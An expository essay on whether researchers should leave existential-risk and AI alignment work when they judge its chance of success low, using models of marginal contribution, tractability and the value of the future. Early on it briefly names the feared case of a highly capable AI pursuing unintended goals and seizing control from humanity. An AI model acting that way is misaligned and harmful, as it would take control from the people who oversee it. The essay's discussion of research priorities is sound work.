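# Why researchers might abandon work on existential risk when they think it unlikely to succeed

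## What it means to judge the chance of success low

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers work to lower such risks, while others accept that the danger is real but leave the work, or never start it, because they think it will probably fail. This is puzzling because a researcher who comes to see catastrophe as nearly certain appears to have both the strongest possible reason to help and no reason at all. The worse the danger looks, the more the work seems to matter, but the less it seems likely to achieve.

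In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, in which humanity goes extinct early, survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches maturity in good order but later ruins itself. He thought that most of the risk comes from human activity, especially new technology. He called estimates of 10–20% for the century "fairly typical" among people who had looked into it, but said they rely heavily on subjective judgement. The exact definition is still open, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. The definition affects estimates of the odds, because someone who counts a badly flawed future as failure will put the chance of success lower than someone who counts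 only extinction.

Most of the recent argument about giving up concerns artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train these systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot read off from the code what a system will pursue in a situation its training did not cover. The fear is that a system far more capable than people, pursuing something nobody intended, could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. In an older profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and noted that some experts said 0.5% and others well over 50%. He estimated that around 300 people were working directly on preventing it, with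 a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

### Three separate judgements

A person who calls the work hopeless may mean that catastrophe is likely unless somebody prevents it, that the whole field's present and future efforts will probably fail to prevent it, or that her own work would change little. People shift between these claims, though one can easily be true when another is false. An asteroid on course for Earth would certainly cause disaster if nobody responded, but a space agency with decades of warning might have an excellent chance of deflecting it.

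The chance of success is the probability that humanity avoids the catastrophe, whoever deserves the credit. People in AI safety more often quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. That figure normally takes everyone's efforts into account, so someone with a p(doom) of 95% is predicting that the field will fail. The figure does not measure the marginal contribution of one more researcher or one more year of work, which is how much either would change the chance of success.

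Two lines of invented numbers show the gap:

- Without her, the chance of success is 5.000%.
- With her, the chance of success is 5.001%.

Suppose a researcher is considering a field that has about a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill roughly eight billion people. The field will probably fail whether or not she joins, but her work would raise its chance of success by one in 100,000. That saves 80,000 lives in expectation (eight billion multiplied by one in 100,000). She could instead join a field with a 95% chance of success, where she would add a tenth as much to that chance. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, she would do ten times as much expected good in the field that will probably fail.

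A low chance of success limits how much past work can have contributed. If the chance is now 5%, everyone who has worked on the problem so far has together added at most 5 percentage points, or an average of at most about 0.017 points each in a field of 300. This limit doesn't apply to the next person, whose contribution depends on how the chance of success responds to further effort.

All of this assumes that people should go by expected value. Some other decision rules recommend giving up. Bostrom mentions maximin, under which people should choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst case of every action includes extinction, and the rule recommends whatever would be best if extinction were coming soon. Bostrom says this implies that everyone ought to start partying, and he takes that as a reason to reject the rule.

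### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and 80,000 Hours is its best-known source of career advice. It compares problems by their scale, their neglectedness and their tractability, which it calls solvability. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the foundation Coefficient Giving first created the scheme, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each factor is a ratio. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, gives them in words:

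- Scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it full time, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person increases resources by 0.1%, which solves roughly 0.001% of the problem and reduces the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. 80,000 Hours's points system, in which two points stand for a factor of ten, gives the same figure. The example scores 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability. Its total of 26 is halfway between 28, where one extra person reduces existential risk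 by 0.001%, and 24, where the reduction is 0.00001%. The researcher in the earlier invented case would be working on a 28-point problem. 80,000 Hours calls these conversions "extremely approximate" and advises people to use the scores only to compare problems.

None of the three ratios directly measures the chance of success. The closest is tractability, which measures the share of the problem that extra resources would solve in expectation, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem gets six points out of eight for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. Doubling the effort can therefore be very worthwhile even if it fails nine times in ten. In the 80,000 Hours career guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on* likewise says that great size and neglect can make up for a problem's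 apparent difficulty, and that ten people can reasonably try ten different approaches that are each unlikely to work, in the hope that one succeeds.

The ratios also help explain the opening puzzle. Someone who raises her estimate of a risk from 10% to 40% has quadrupled the scale of the problem. If the same bad news makes her halve her estimate of tractability, the case for working on the risk is twice as strong as before. If she cuts tractability by a factor of ten, the case is only two fifths as strong. She has to estimate both effects to know whether the bad news strengthens or weakens the case.

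Some people do estimate both and stay away with good reason. 80,000 Hours uses the example of ageing, which it says causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and which very few institutes try to prevent at the root. One reason for the neglect is that many scientists think the problem is very hard, and 80,000 Hours agrees that this counts heavily against working on it now. But when researchers abandon a problem as hopeless, it becomes more neglected, so under this method each remaining researcher's work appears more valuable. 80,000 Hours partly guards against this by treating neglectedness as a good sign only where others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. A newcomer, however, often cannot tell from outside whether people left a field for bad reasons or because competent researchers tried everything and correctly gave up.

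*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, which applies directly to alignment. Partial progress on some problems may be worth little or nothing until the solution is complete. The essay suggests vaccines, cold fusion and "friendly" AI as candidates, the last on the supposition that any deviation from a perfect design might still be fatal. Solving 1% of such a problem makes little sense except as a 1% chance of solving all of it. The value of a contribution can still be calculated in those terms, but pessimism about the field then sometimes does extend to the individual researcher. If a solution needs a fixed amount of work and the field has no realistic prospect of finishing it before the catastrophe, one more researcher's work is wasted along with everyone else's. If nobody knows how much work is needed, each researcher slightly raises the chance that the field finishes in time.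 Much of the disagreement about whether to quit alignment research is about which of these descriptions is more accurate.

### Why a career is hard to redirect

A researcher who loses faith in a problem cannot redirect her work as easily as a donor can redirect next month's money. *Why read this guide?*, by 80,000 Hours, puts a career at about 80,000 hours (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), and a researcher has to commit those hours in large blocks. She cannot hedge by doing half a doctorate in one field and half in another. She has to judge how the odds will look over many years, and her skills lose value when she moves.

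Research on scientists in general suggests that changing topics is hard. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it takes substantial targeted funding to draw scientists even slightly towards new topics. In an earlier summary, LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30% takes roughly $4 million in expected funding. Hill, Yin and colleagues followed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further its author moves from earlier work.

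*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large public university and found a smaller version of the same penalty among people early in their careers. An average-sized change of field was associated with a 5.3% lower probability of admission (0.8 percentage points, against a base rate of 15%). Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time, with no compensating advantage in publications or citations. The study is observational. It controlled for grades, which were somewhat lower among the applicants who moved furthest, but could not control for everything. None of these studies looked at existential risk in particular, where a machine-learning researcher may be able to move from safety work to an ordinary industry job without changing field.

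The difficulty of switching fields discourages a chemist who thinks alignment research is unlikely to succeed from retraining for it, and it also keeps an alignment researcher in the field after she has stopped believing in the work. Staying is therefore weak evidence that a researcher is hopeful. The difficulty also makes it sensible to try a field on a small scale before committing to it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends starting with a few hours of reading, moving on to conversations and a project of one to four weeks, and only then taking a placement or a degree.

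The same guide defines personal fit as how well someone expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field, and multiplies it by the job's average impact. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, a person expects to be average in one job and in the top 30% in another, where people in the top 30% produce twice the average. The second job may be the better choice for her even if the first is up to twice as valuable for the typical worker.

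A low chance of success can legitimately count by itself only through its effect on a researcher's personal fit. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who enters an area she finds totally demotivating will have almost no impact there. A researcher who cannot concentrate because she expects her project to fail has a low personal fit for it, so she has a reason to leave even if the odds are no reason for anybody else to. Whether low odds do reduce effort in this way is an empirical question.

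### Four responses, and one that looks the same

People who judge the chance of success low can respond in at least four ways. Some never enter the field. They read about the problem, decide that nothing will work and choose another career, and they are nearly impossible to count because they were never on a staff list. Some leave work on the risk altogether. Others switch to a different approach to the same risk, as when an alignment researcher loses faith in technical solutions and goes into government to argue for regulation. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* lists research, policy, nonprofit work and journalism among the routes open to them. Others stay in their jobs but try less hard, which colleagues may notice but which will not show up in statistics.

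The distinction between leaving existential risk work and switching to another approach within it matters most for interpreting what people do. Thinking one research programme is unlikely to succeed is a good reason to switch but a poor reason to leave the field, unless the other approaches look just as bad or the person has no aptitude for them. To colleagues at the old laboratory, though, the two departures look identical.

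A researcher may also leave because she thinks the problem is nearly solved, or because she expects AI companies to solve it in the ordinary course of business. She thinks success is likely but that her own work would add little to the chance of it. A headcount doesn't distinguish her departure from that of a colleague who left in despair.

No single kind of evidence can settle how often low odds lead researchers to leave the field, or whether they should. Formal models can establish whether leaving follows from given assumptions about effort and success, but not whether anybody reasons that way. Surveys and interviews can record what researchers believe about the odds and what they say they plan to do. Headcounts show whether a field is growing, though a growing field can still be losing its pessimists. Psychological experiments come closest to isolating a cause, since the experimenter can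 change the stated odds and see how effort changes, but the tasks are short and the stakes are small. The recorded decisions of institutes, funders and individual researchers involve real stakes, but there are few of them. They also come from people who chose to explain themselves in public, and someone who has already decided to leave may give the reason that sounds best.

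## Models of what one more researcher adds

A researcher who gives a field a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe still has to estimate how much her joining would raise that chance. Two simple models of how success depends on effort have circulated in effective altruism, and they lead pessimists to different conclusions. In one, success follows a logistic curve, so very low odds mean that each researcher adds little. In the other, nobody knows how hard the problem is, and becoming much more pessimistic may only halve what one more researcher adds.

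### The logistic success curve

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 10% chance means odds of one to nine. On a logistic success curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the field starts. People in AI safety mostly know the curve from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who places humanity near the bottom.

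We should expect this shape if a field succeeds when the quality of its work passes some threshold, and luck scatters that quality around an average in a bell-shaped pattern called the logistic distribution. Research raises the average, and each unit of research adds the same log odds whether the threshold is low or high. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on how much a result helped while disagreeing about how high the threshold is.

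Write P for the chance of success, x for effort, k for the log odds that one unit of effort adds, and B for the log odds with no effort at all:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = B + kx

The left side changes by 1/(P(1 − P)) for each small change in P, and the right side changes by k for each unit of x. Setting the two changes equal gives the slope of the curve:

dP/dx = kP(1 − P)

The psychologist John Atkinson used the same product, P(1 − P), in a formula for motivation. Here it measures what a little more effort adds to the chance of success. The table shows the effect of a larger contribution, a project that doubles the odds.

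| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The same project is worth 17 times as much when the field has a 50% chance of success as when it has a 1% chance. When P is small, 1 − P is almost 1, so the gain is roughly proportional to P. In this range, a researcher whose estimate of P is a tenth of a colleague's should expect her own contribution to be about a tenth as large. On this model, a low chance of success is a reason to expect little from one's own work.

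The curve is as flat near the top as near the bottom, with a slope of 0.0099k at both 99% and 1%, compared with 0.25k at 50%. Anyone who leaves a field because its chance of success is 1% should be equally willing to leave one whose chance is 99%.

All of this holds k fixed. In the earlier invented example, a researcher added ten times as much to the chance of success in a field at 5% as in one at 95%. The slopes at 5% and 95% are equal, so k must be ten times larger in the field that will probably fail. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) notes that effort may achieve a lot even when success is very unlikely, because it may move the log odds a long way. It adds that k varies enormously between problems, and that successive units of effort on the same problem may also shift the log odds by very different amounts. Anyone who compares two fields only by their chances of success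 assumes, usually without noticing, that k is the same in both.

The logistic curve also implies that bad news strengthens the case for working on a risk until the odds of success are even, and weakens it after that. Forethought shows that tractability in the 80,000 Hours sense equals the slope multiplied by total effort and divided by the remaining risk. On a logistic curve this comes to kPx, so at a given level of effort tractability is proportional to P, the chance of success. If a researcher's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 40%, the scale of the problem quadruples while tractability falls by a third, so the case for the work becomes about 2.7 times as strong. If her estimate then rises from 40% to 99%, scale grows by a factor of 2.5 but tractability falls by a factor of 60, so the case becomes about one twenty-fourth as strong.

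### Being unsure of the odds

Few people can say exactly where on the curve they stand. Forethought gives the example of a lobbyist working on a bill before a city council. The members may be undecided, in which case lobbying might change the outcome. Or the mayor may have already decided and the members will follow him, but the lobbyist doesn't know which way he went. She gives the bill even odds in both cases, but in the second her lobbying will probably achieve nothing.

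If a person's average estimate of P is m, her expected slope is

k × (m(1 − m) − the variance of her estimate)

because the average of P − P² is m minus the average of P², and the average of P² is m² plus the variance. Holding the average fixed, more uncertainty always lowers the expected slope. It reaches zero for someone who is sure that the outcome is already settled and only unsure which way.

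However, holding the average fixed is not always the right comparison for a pessimist. Suppose a researcher's best guess is that alignment has a 0.1% chance of success, but she gives 20% credence to the true chance being 50%. Her expected slope is about 0.05k, or 50 times the slope at 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which her best guess is wrong. She therefore has much more reason to stay than her best guess suggests, and she should choose projects that would help in that case.

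Forethought applied the formula to the chance that humanity, if it survives, has a mostly great future. Spreading credence widely over the possible values of that chance lowered the expected effect of extra effort by about 60%, compared with being certain of the average value. Forethought estimates a smaller reduction for survival, because there is more evidence about survival, and considers even a factor of two small given how little anyone knows.

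Much of the argument about alignment is therefore about where we are on the curve. *Success without dignity*, an essay on avoiding an AI takeover, argues that "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that every improvement in the situation helps the odds. If it is right that events could still go many different ways, extra effort matters most now. On Yudkowsky's pessimistic view, we are on the flat part of the curve, where the same effort barely changes the odds.

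### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

While a logistic curve starts from the chance of success, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) starts one step earlier, with how much work the problem needs. It supposes that each problem has a threshold, D. Putting in D units of resources solves the problem completely, and putting in less achieves nothing. People can estimate D fairly well for some projects, such as giving every child a laptop. For fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture or machine superintelligence, they may not know it to within a factor of ten.

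Cotton-Barratt represented that ignorance by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, the effort needed, between the lowest and highest plausible values, x and y. Every doubling of effort within that range is then equally likely to reach the solution. Before work starts, the chance that z units of effort will be enough is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Now suppose the field has spent z units and failed. Everyone can rule out the values of D below z and spread the probability over what remains, from z to y. The chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem becomes

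1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose a field has spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem that might need as many as one million. The maximum is 1,000 times the work already done, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so one more researcher-year has about a one in 6,900 chance of producing the solution. A more pessimistic researcher might put the maximum at one billion researcher-years. The ratio is then one million, its logarithm is about 13.8, and the chance falls to about one in 13,800. Raising the maximum a thousandfold therefore only halves the value of the next year's work.

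The work already done matters more. If the field had spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, with the ceiling still at one million, another year would have about a one in 46,000 chance of success. Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a version without a ceiling for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The chance depends on z in the same way in their version, where it is α/z and α describes how fast the probability falls at higher difficulties.

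The formula assumes that a solution exists. In the discussion under the post, Cotton-Barratt said that anyone who doubts this should multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. A researcher who thinks alignment has a 10% chance of being solvable would cut the figure of one in 6,900 to one in 69,000. The field's failures should also lower that probability. If she began at 50%, and the field has since covered half of the plausible range without success, she should now be at one third. This doubt would cut the value of her work a thousandfold only if she were 99.9% sure that the problem is impossible.

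The Global Priorities Project post describes cases in which the even spread is wrong. A project may include 1,000 units of predictable drudgery, so it can't be finished with less. Or there may be a slow, sure method that takes 100,000 units, which puts a large lump of probability at that level. People can also often see that a solution isn't imminent, as with fusion, where nobody expects an extra $100 to finish the job today.

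### What a deadline changes

Cotton-Barratt reasoned that somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so he valued extra work mainly for making the solution come sooner. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time total work reached 100 times its present level. In his simplest formula, the return on a dollar is the annual benefit times that 50%, divided by the product of annual spending and ln(100), which comes to about $22.

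A solution to an existential risk is worthless if it arrives after the catastrophe. Let Z be the total work everyone else will have done before the catastrophe. An extra researcher-year makes a difference only if the threshold lies between Z and Z + 1, so its value is 1/(Z × ln(y/z)). The larger total Z has replaced z outside the logarithm. The 2024 essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets up the problem in the same way.

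The table applies this to a field that has already spent 1,000 researcher-years.

| Most work it could need (researcher-years) | Work done by the deadline | Chance that a solution exists | Chance of success in time | Added by one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100% | 33% | 14.5 in a million |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 17% | 7.2 in a million |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 1.4 in a million |
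| 1 million | 1,100 | 100% | 1.4% | 132 in a million |

An extra year of work adds most in the field with the lowest chance of success, because that field has little time left and one more year is a larger share of all the work that will ever count. A near deadline also leaves each person fewer years to contribute, so their total contribution may be smaller than with a distant deadline. But for someone deciding how to spend the next year, being almost out of time is very different from working on a problem that may be impossible.

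### Why the models disagree

Both models can treat success as crossing a threshold of unknown height. A researcher's contribution is then the probability that the threshold lies just beyond what the field would reach without her. The models differ in how they spread probability over the possible heights. On a logistic curve, most of it clusters around one level of difficulty and thins out quickly on either side, so somebody at the bottom of the curve is fairly confident that the problem needs far more work than it will get. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, nobody has that confidence, and a good deal of probability always remains on the solution being within reach.

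It is hard to become very pessimistic through ignorance alone. For the field in the table that will have done 10,000 researcher-years by the deadline, lowering the chance of success to 0.1% just by raising the ceiling would mean supposing that the problem might need 10^1000 times the work done so far. A researcher who gives odds of 0.1% must therefore know, or think she knows, something specific. She may believe that a solution almost certainly doesn't exist, that any solution needs more work than the field can do, or that the catastrophe is very close. Asking her which of these she believes would be more useful than asking for her p(doom).

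*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay, illustrates what a specific belief about the problem's difficulty might look like. It places alignment between the steam engine and the Apollo programme in person-years of effort, and guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on course to finish in time. If the field has spent 1,000 researcher-years so far, that guess implies a total of 5,000 to 10,000. If that range were certain and the field would reach only 4,000 by the deadline, one more researcher would add nothing. If the total could instead be anywhere from 2,000 to 25,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one more researcher-year would raise the chance of finishing in time by about one in 10,000.

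*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against a related mistake in the opposite direction. People sometimes argue that the world is not on course to solve a problem but that one determined push would solve it, so the push is worth as much as the solution itself. This argument treats their best guess of the problem's difficulty as certain. The essay instead recommends "moderate fatalism", in which a researcher expects that she probably won't make the difference but works anyway because a small chance of doing so is enough.

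### Numbers for AI safety

Cotton-Barratt also argued that whole fields, which contain many separate problems, tend to show logarithmic returns. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and a similar pattern in new drug approvals in the United States. He expects the pattern to fail at the beginning and end of a field. One study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so if alignment still counts as a new field, the logarithmic model may underestimate what a new researcher adds. However, counting contributors is only a rough way to measure progress.

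*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes logarithmic returns to adding people, a current field of 350, and an ideal workforce of 100,000. It also assumes that growing from nothing to the ideal would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, one more career reduces the risk by 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000), or about 49 in a million. For a field of 1,000 people, the reduction is only about 17 in a million. A version with linear returns, in which growth to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, gives 10 in a million.

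The essay calls its models "extremely naive and simple", and a pessimist would reject their assumption that 100,000 people working on the problem would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. Someone who expects a 99% chance of doom even with that many people working on it must think they would reduce the risk by at most one point. The logarithm determines how the field's total contribution is divided among its members, but it doesn't show that the total is large.

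Another version of the model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that a tenth of the people produce nine tenths of the benefit, and that the present field is already cutting the risk by 10 percentage points. The median worker then reduces the risk by 31 in a million and the mean worker by 286 in a million. A newcomer who has no idea how good she will be should estimate her contribution as closer to the mean. If she learns that she is a median worker, her expected contribution falls by a factor of about nine, whatever the field's chances of success.

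However, dividing the field's achievement by its headcount gives an average, and the next person usually adds less than that. A commenter made this objection to *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, which had divided a 10% chance of averting disaster among the expected number of researchers. The commenter wrote that the chance with 500 people is surely much more than half the chance with 1,000, and suggested assigning a reduction in risk to each doubling of effort instead. He also noted that effort can reduce the risk by more if doom is likely without it. Another commenter doubted that anybody could work out how the chance changes as researchers are added, since a field may need a whole organisation before it achieves anything, and returns can rise before they fall.

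### How much tractability can vary

If returns are roughly logarithmic, there is a limit to how much less tractable one problem can be than another. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, imagines someone who concedes that one cause is 300 times larger than another but dismisses it as perhaps 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks the claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds.

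Kwa starts from a problem on which doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. On a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would give only a 1% chance, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get an expected 10% of the way. He thinks humanity would do much better than that on most problems that have a solution, even a Mars colony or the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would be nearly certain to be solved by a single doubling, and large, neglected problems that easy are rare. That leaves tractability varying by a factor of about 100, whereas the 80,000 Hours scale allows for a factor of 10,000.

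A factor of 100 is still a lot to somebody choosing between two careers, since it is the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in a million. But the argument does rule out ignoring a problem altogether because of a vague sense that it is very hard.

Kwa allows for exceptions when the problem has no solution even in theory, or when returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern. In clearing a heap of rubbish, for example, each hired worker removes about as much as the last. A commenter gave the example of the COVID vaccine. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to supply billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have mattered a great deal.

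Pessimists about alignment most often need the exception for problems with no plan of attack. Kwa takes it from *You and Your Research*, a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) on why so few scientists make significant contributions. Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," he said. A would-be teleportation researcher could study a neighbouring part of physics, but that route is so indirect that it would probably fail.

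One reader of Kwa's post applied the test to alignment, quoting Rob Bensinger's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Whether a field has a promising angle of attack is partly a matter of judgement, and in a young field one good idea can change that judgement. Still, asking a pessimist whether there is one is better than asking how likely success is, because the answer bears directly on what her next year of work could do.

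Commenters on Kwa's post discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One said the chance that another 100 hours would be enough was probably more than 1%, since she might find a trick. Someone replied that it could reasonably be lower if she had already tried every tool she knew and could not learn new ones. A later commenter went back and forth, and concluded that the answer depended partly on whether she could learn new material. An academic field can, which favours the higher figure for alignment. A single researcher who has run out of ideas may be more like the stuck student, and could have good reason to change approach even while the field has good reason to continue.

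### Several risks at once

The models so far cover one catastrophe at a time. Humanity has to survive all of them, and if the risks are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If a researcher could cut the risk of a fatal pandemic from 10% to 9%, and pandemics were the only danger, she would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91%. If there were also a 90% risk from AI, she would raise it from 9% to 9.1%, because AI would still kill the people she saved in nine cases out of ten.

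*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* turns this into a rule for choosing a cause. Let p be the probability that a given risk destroys humanity, d the amount by which one career would reduce it, and S the overall chance of survival. The career changes one factor in the product from 1 − p to 1 − p + d and leaves the others alone, so the overall chance rises by

S × d / (1 − p)

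A researcher should pick the cause with the largest d/(1 − p), where p is the risk of catastrophe from that cause and d is the amount by which she can reduce p. She can ignore S, the chance of surviving all the risks without her work, because it is the same whichever cause she picks. In the author's example, the risks are 90% from AI, 10% from pandemics and 1% from asteroids. To justify choosing pandemics over AI, she would have to cut the pandemic risk by at least nine times as many percentage points as she could cut the AI risk.

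The reduction here is absolute, as the author confirmed in a reply, so d is the number of percentage points removed. This favors AI work in the example, because it may be far harder to remove a point from a 90% risk than from a 10% one. Proportional cuts would favor AI work even more. If one career removed a hundredth of whichever risk the researcher chose, it would take 0.9 points off the AI risk or 0.1 off the pandemic risk, and AI work would be 81 times better.

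A harder test is to give each risk a logistic curve with the same k, since that curve is nearly flat when survival is unlikely. If the risk is 90% from AI and 10% from pandemics, the two curves have equal slopes, but AI work is still nine times as valuable because the pandemic researcher's gains count only if humanity also survives AI. If the chance of surviving AI falls to 0.1%, AI work is worth about a ninetieth of what it was and pandemic work a hundredth, so AI work is now about ten times as valuable as pandemic work. Under these assumptions, despair about the largest risk gives a researcher no reason to move to a smaller one. But because it lowers the value of all work on existential risk, it does give her a reason to consider causes whose benefits arrive before the catastrophe, such as treating disease. Pandemic work also has some of these earlier benefits, which the model leaves out.

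The comparison also depends on k, which may well be larger for pandemics because the methods are better understood. If an hour of pandemic work moves the log odds 20 times as far, pandemic work is the better choice.

The other weak point is the assumption that risks are independent. A reader of *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* objected that some uncertainties, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affect many risks at once. The author replied that uncertainty about AI and uncertainty about pandemics are probably unrelated. If they are related, the pandemic researcher should multiply her reduction in pandemic risk by the chance of surviving AI in the futures where her work prevents the pandemic. Governments that handle pandemics well may also handle AI well, and if the chance of surviving AI in those futures is 30% instead of 10%,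 her work is three times as valuable. Forethought recommends that anyone working on one of several such factors plan as though the others will turn out well, because the work matters only if they do.

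## Whether very large stakes outweigh low odds

A researcher who adds very little to the chance of preventing an existential catastrophe may still have a strong reason to stay in the field if enough would be lost. Bostrom argued that the loss would be so large that almost any contribution is worth making.

Nick Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10^16 future lives. It assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, each living about a century. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, saves 100 million lives in expectation. Counting minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe raises the estimate to at least 10^52 lives, and he thought the argument would still hold if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right.

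Bostrom therefore proposed a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral ends.

The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, and whether or not the person exists yet. People must be willing to go by expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. And if humanity escapes this catastrophe, it must have a good chance of surviving for most of the billion years.

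If all of this holds, low odds almost never justify leaving. Suppose a field has a 1% chance of success, a researcher's career would raise that chance by one in a million, and she could save 1,000 lives in another career. With 10^16 lives at stake, her research would save ten billion in expectation. She should leave only if her career would raise the chance by less than one in ten trillion. On the logistic curve, when the field's chance of success is small, a researcher's contribution shrinks in proportion to it, so the field's chance would have to fall from 1% to one in a billion.

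### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the last assumption. He argues that believing existential risk is high this century, perhaps 20%, tends to undermine the claim that work on it has overriding importance, because a species that faces such dangers every century probably has a short future. Many people who make that claim also believe the risk is this high, and they usually think the high risk supports it.

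His simplest model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1% per century.

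Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Halving the larger risk removes more risk, but there is a shorter future to save. The gain can never exceed v, the value of one century. If we instead compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, the work looks worse to a pessimist, because each point is worth a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%.

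Thorstad tried more generous assumptions. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and v is the value of the present century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.56v. The value becomes enormous when growth is rapid and risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v, but a pessimist cannot use that figure because they think the risk is high.

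The model greatly reduces the stakes but doesn't make the work worthless. Suppose each century contains ten billion lives and every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives, so a researcher who raises the chance of survival by one in a million saves 50,000 lives in expectation. That is still better than saving 1,000 in another career. But under this model she should leave if her contribution falls below one in 50 million, which on the logistic curve happens when the field's chance of success falls to about one in 5,000. Some people in AI safety give odds that low, so whether they should stay could depend on the length of the future.

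### The time of perils

A pessimist can still argue that the stakes are very large by supposing that the danger is temporary. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself before it has learned to manage the danger. If humanity survives this period, the risk will fall and stay low.

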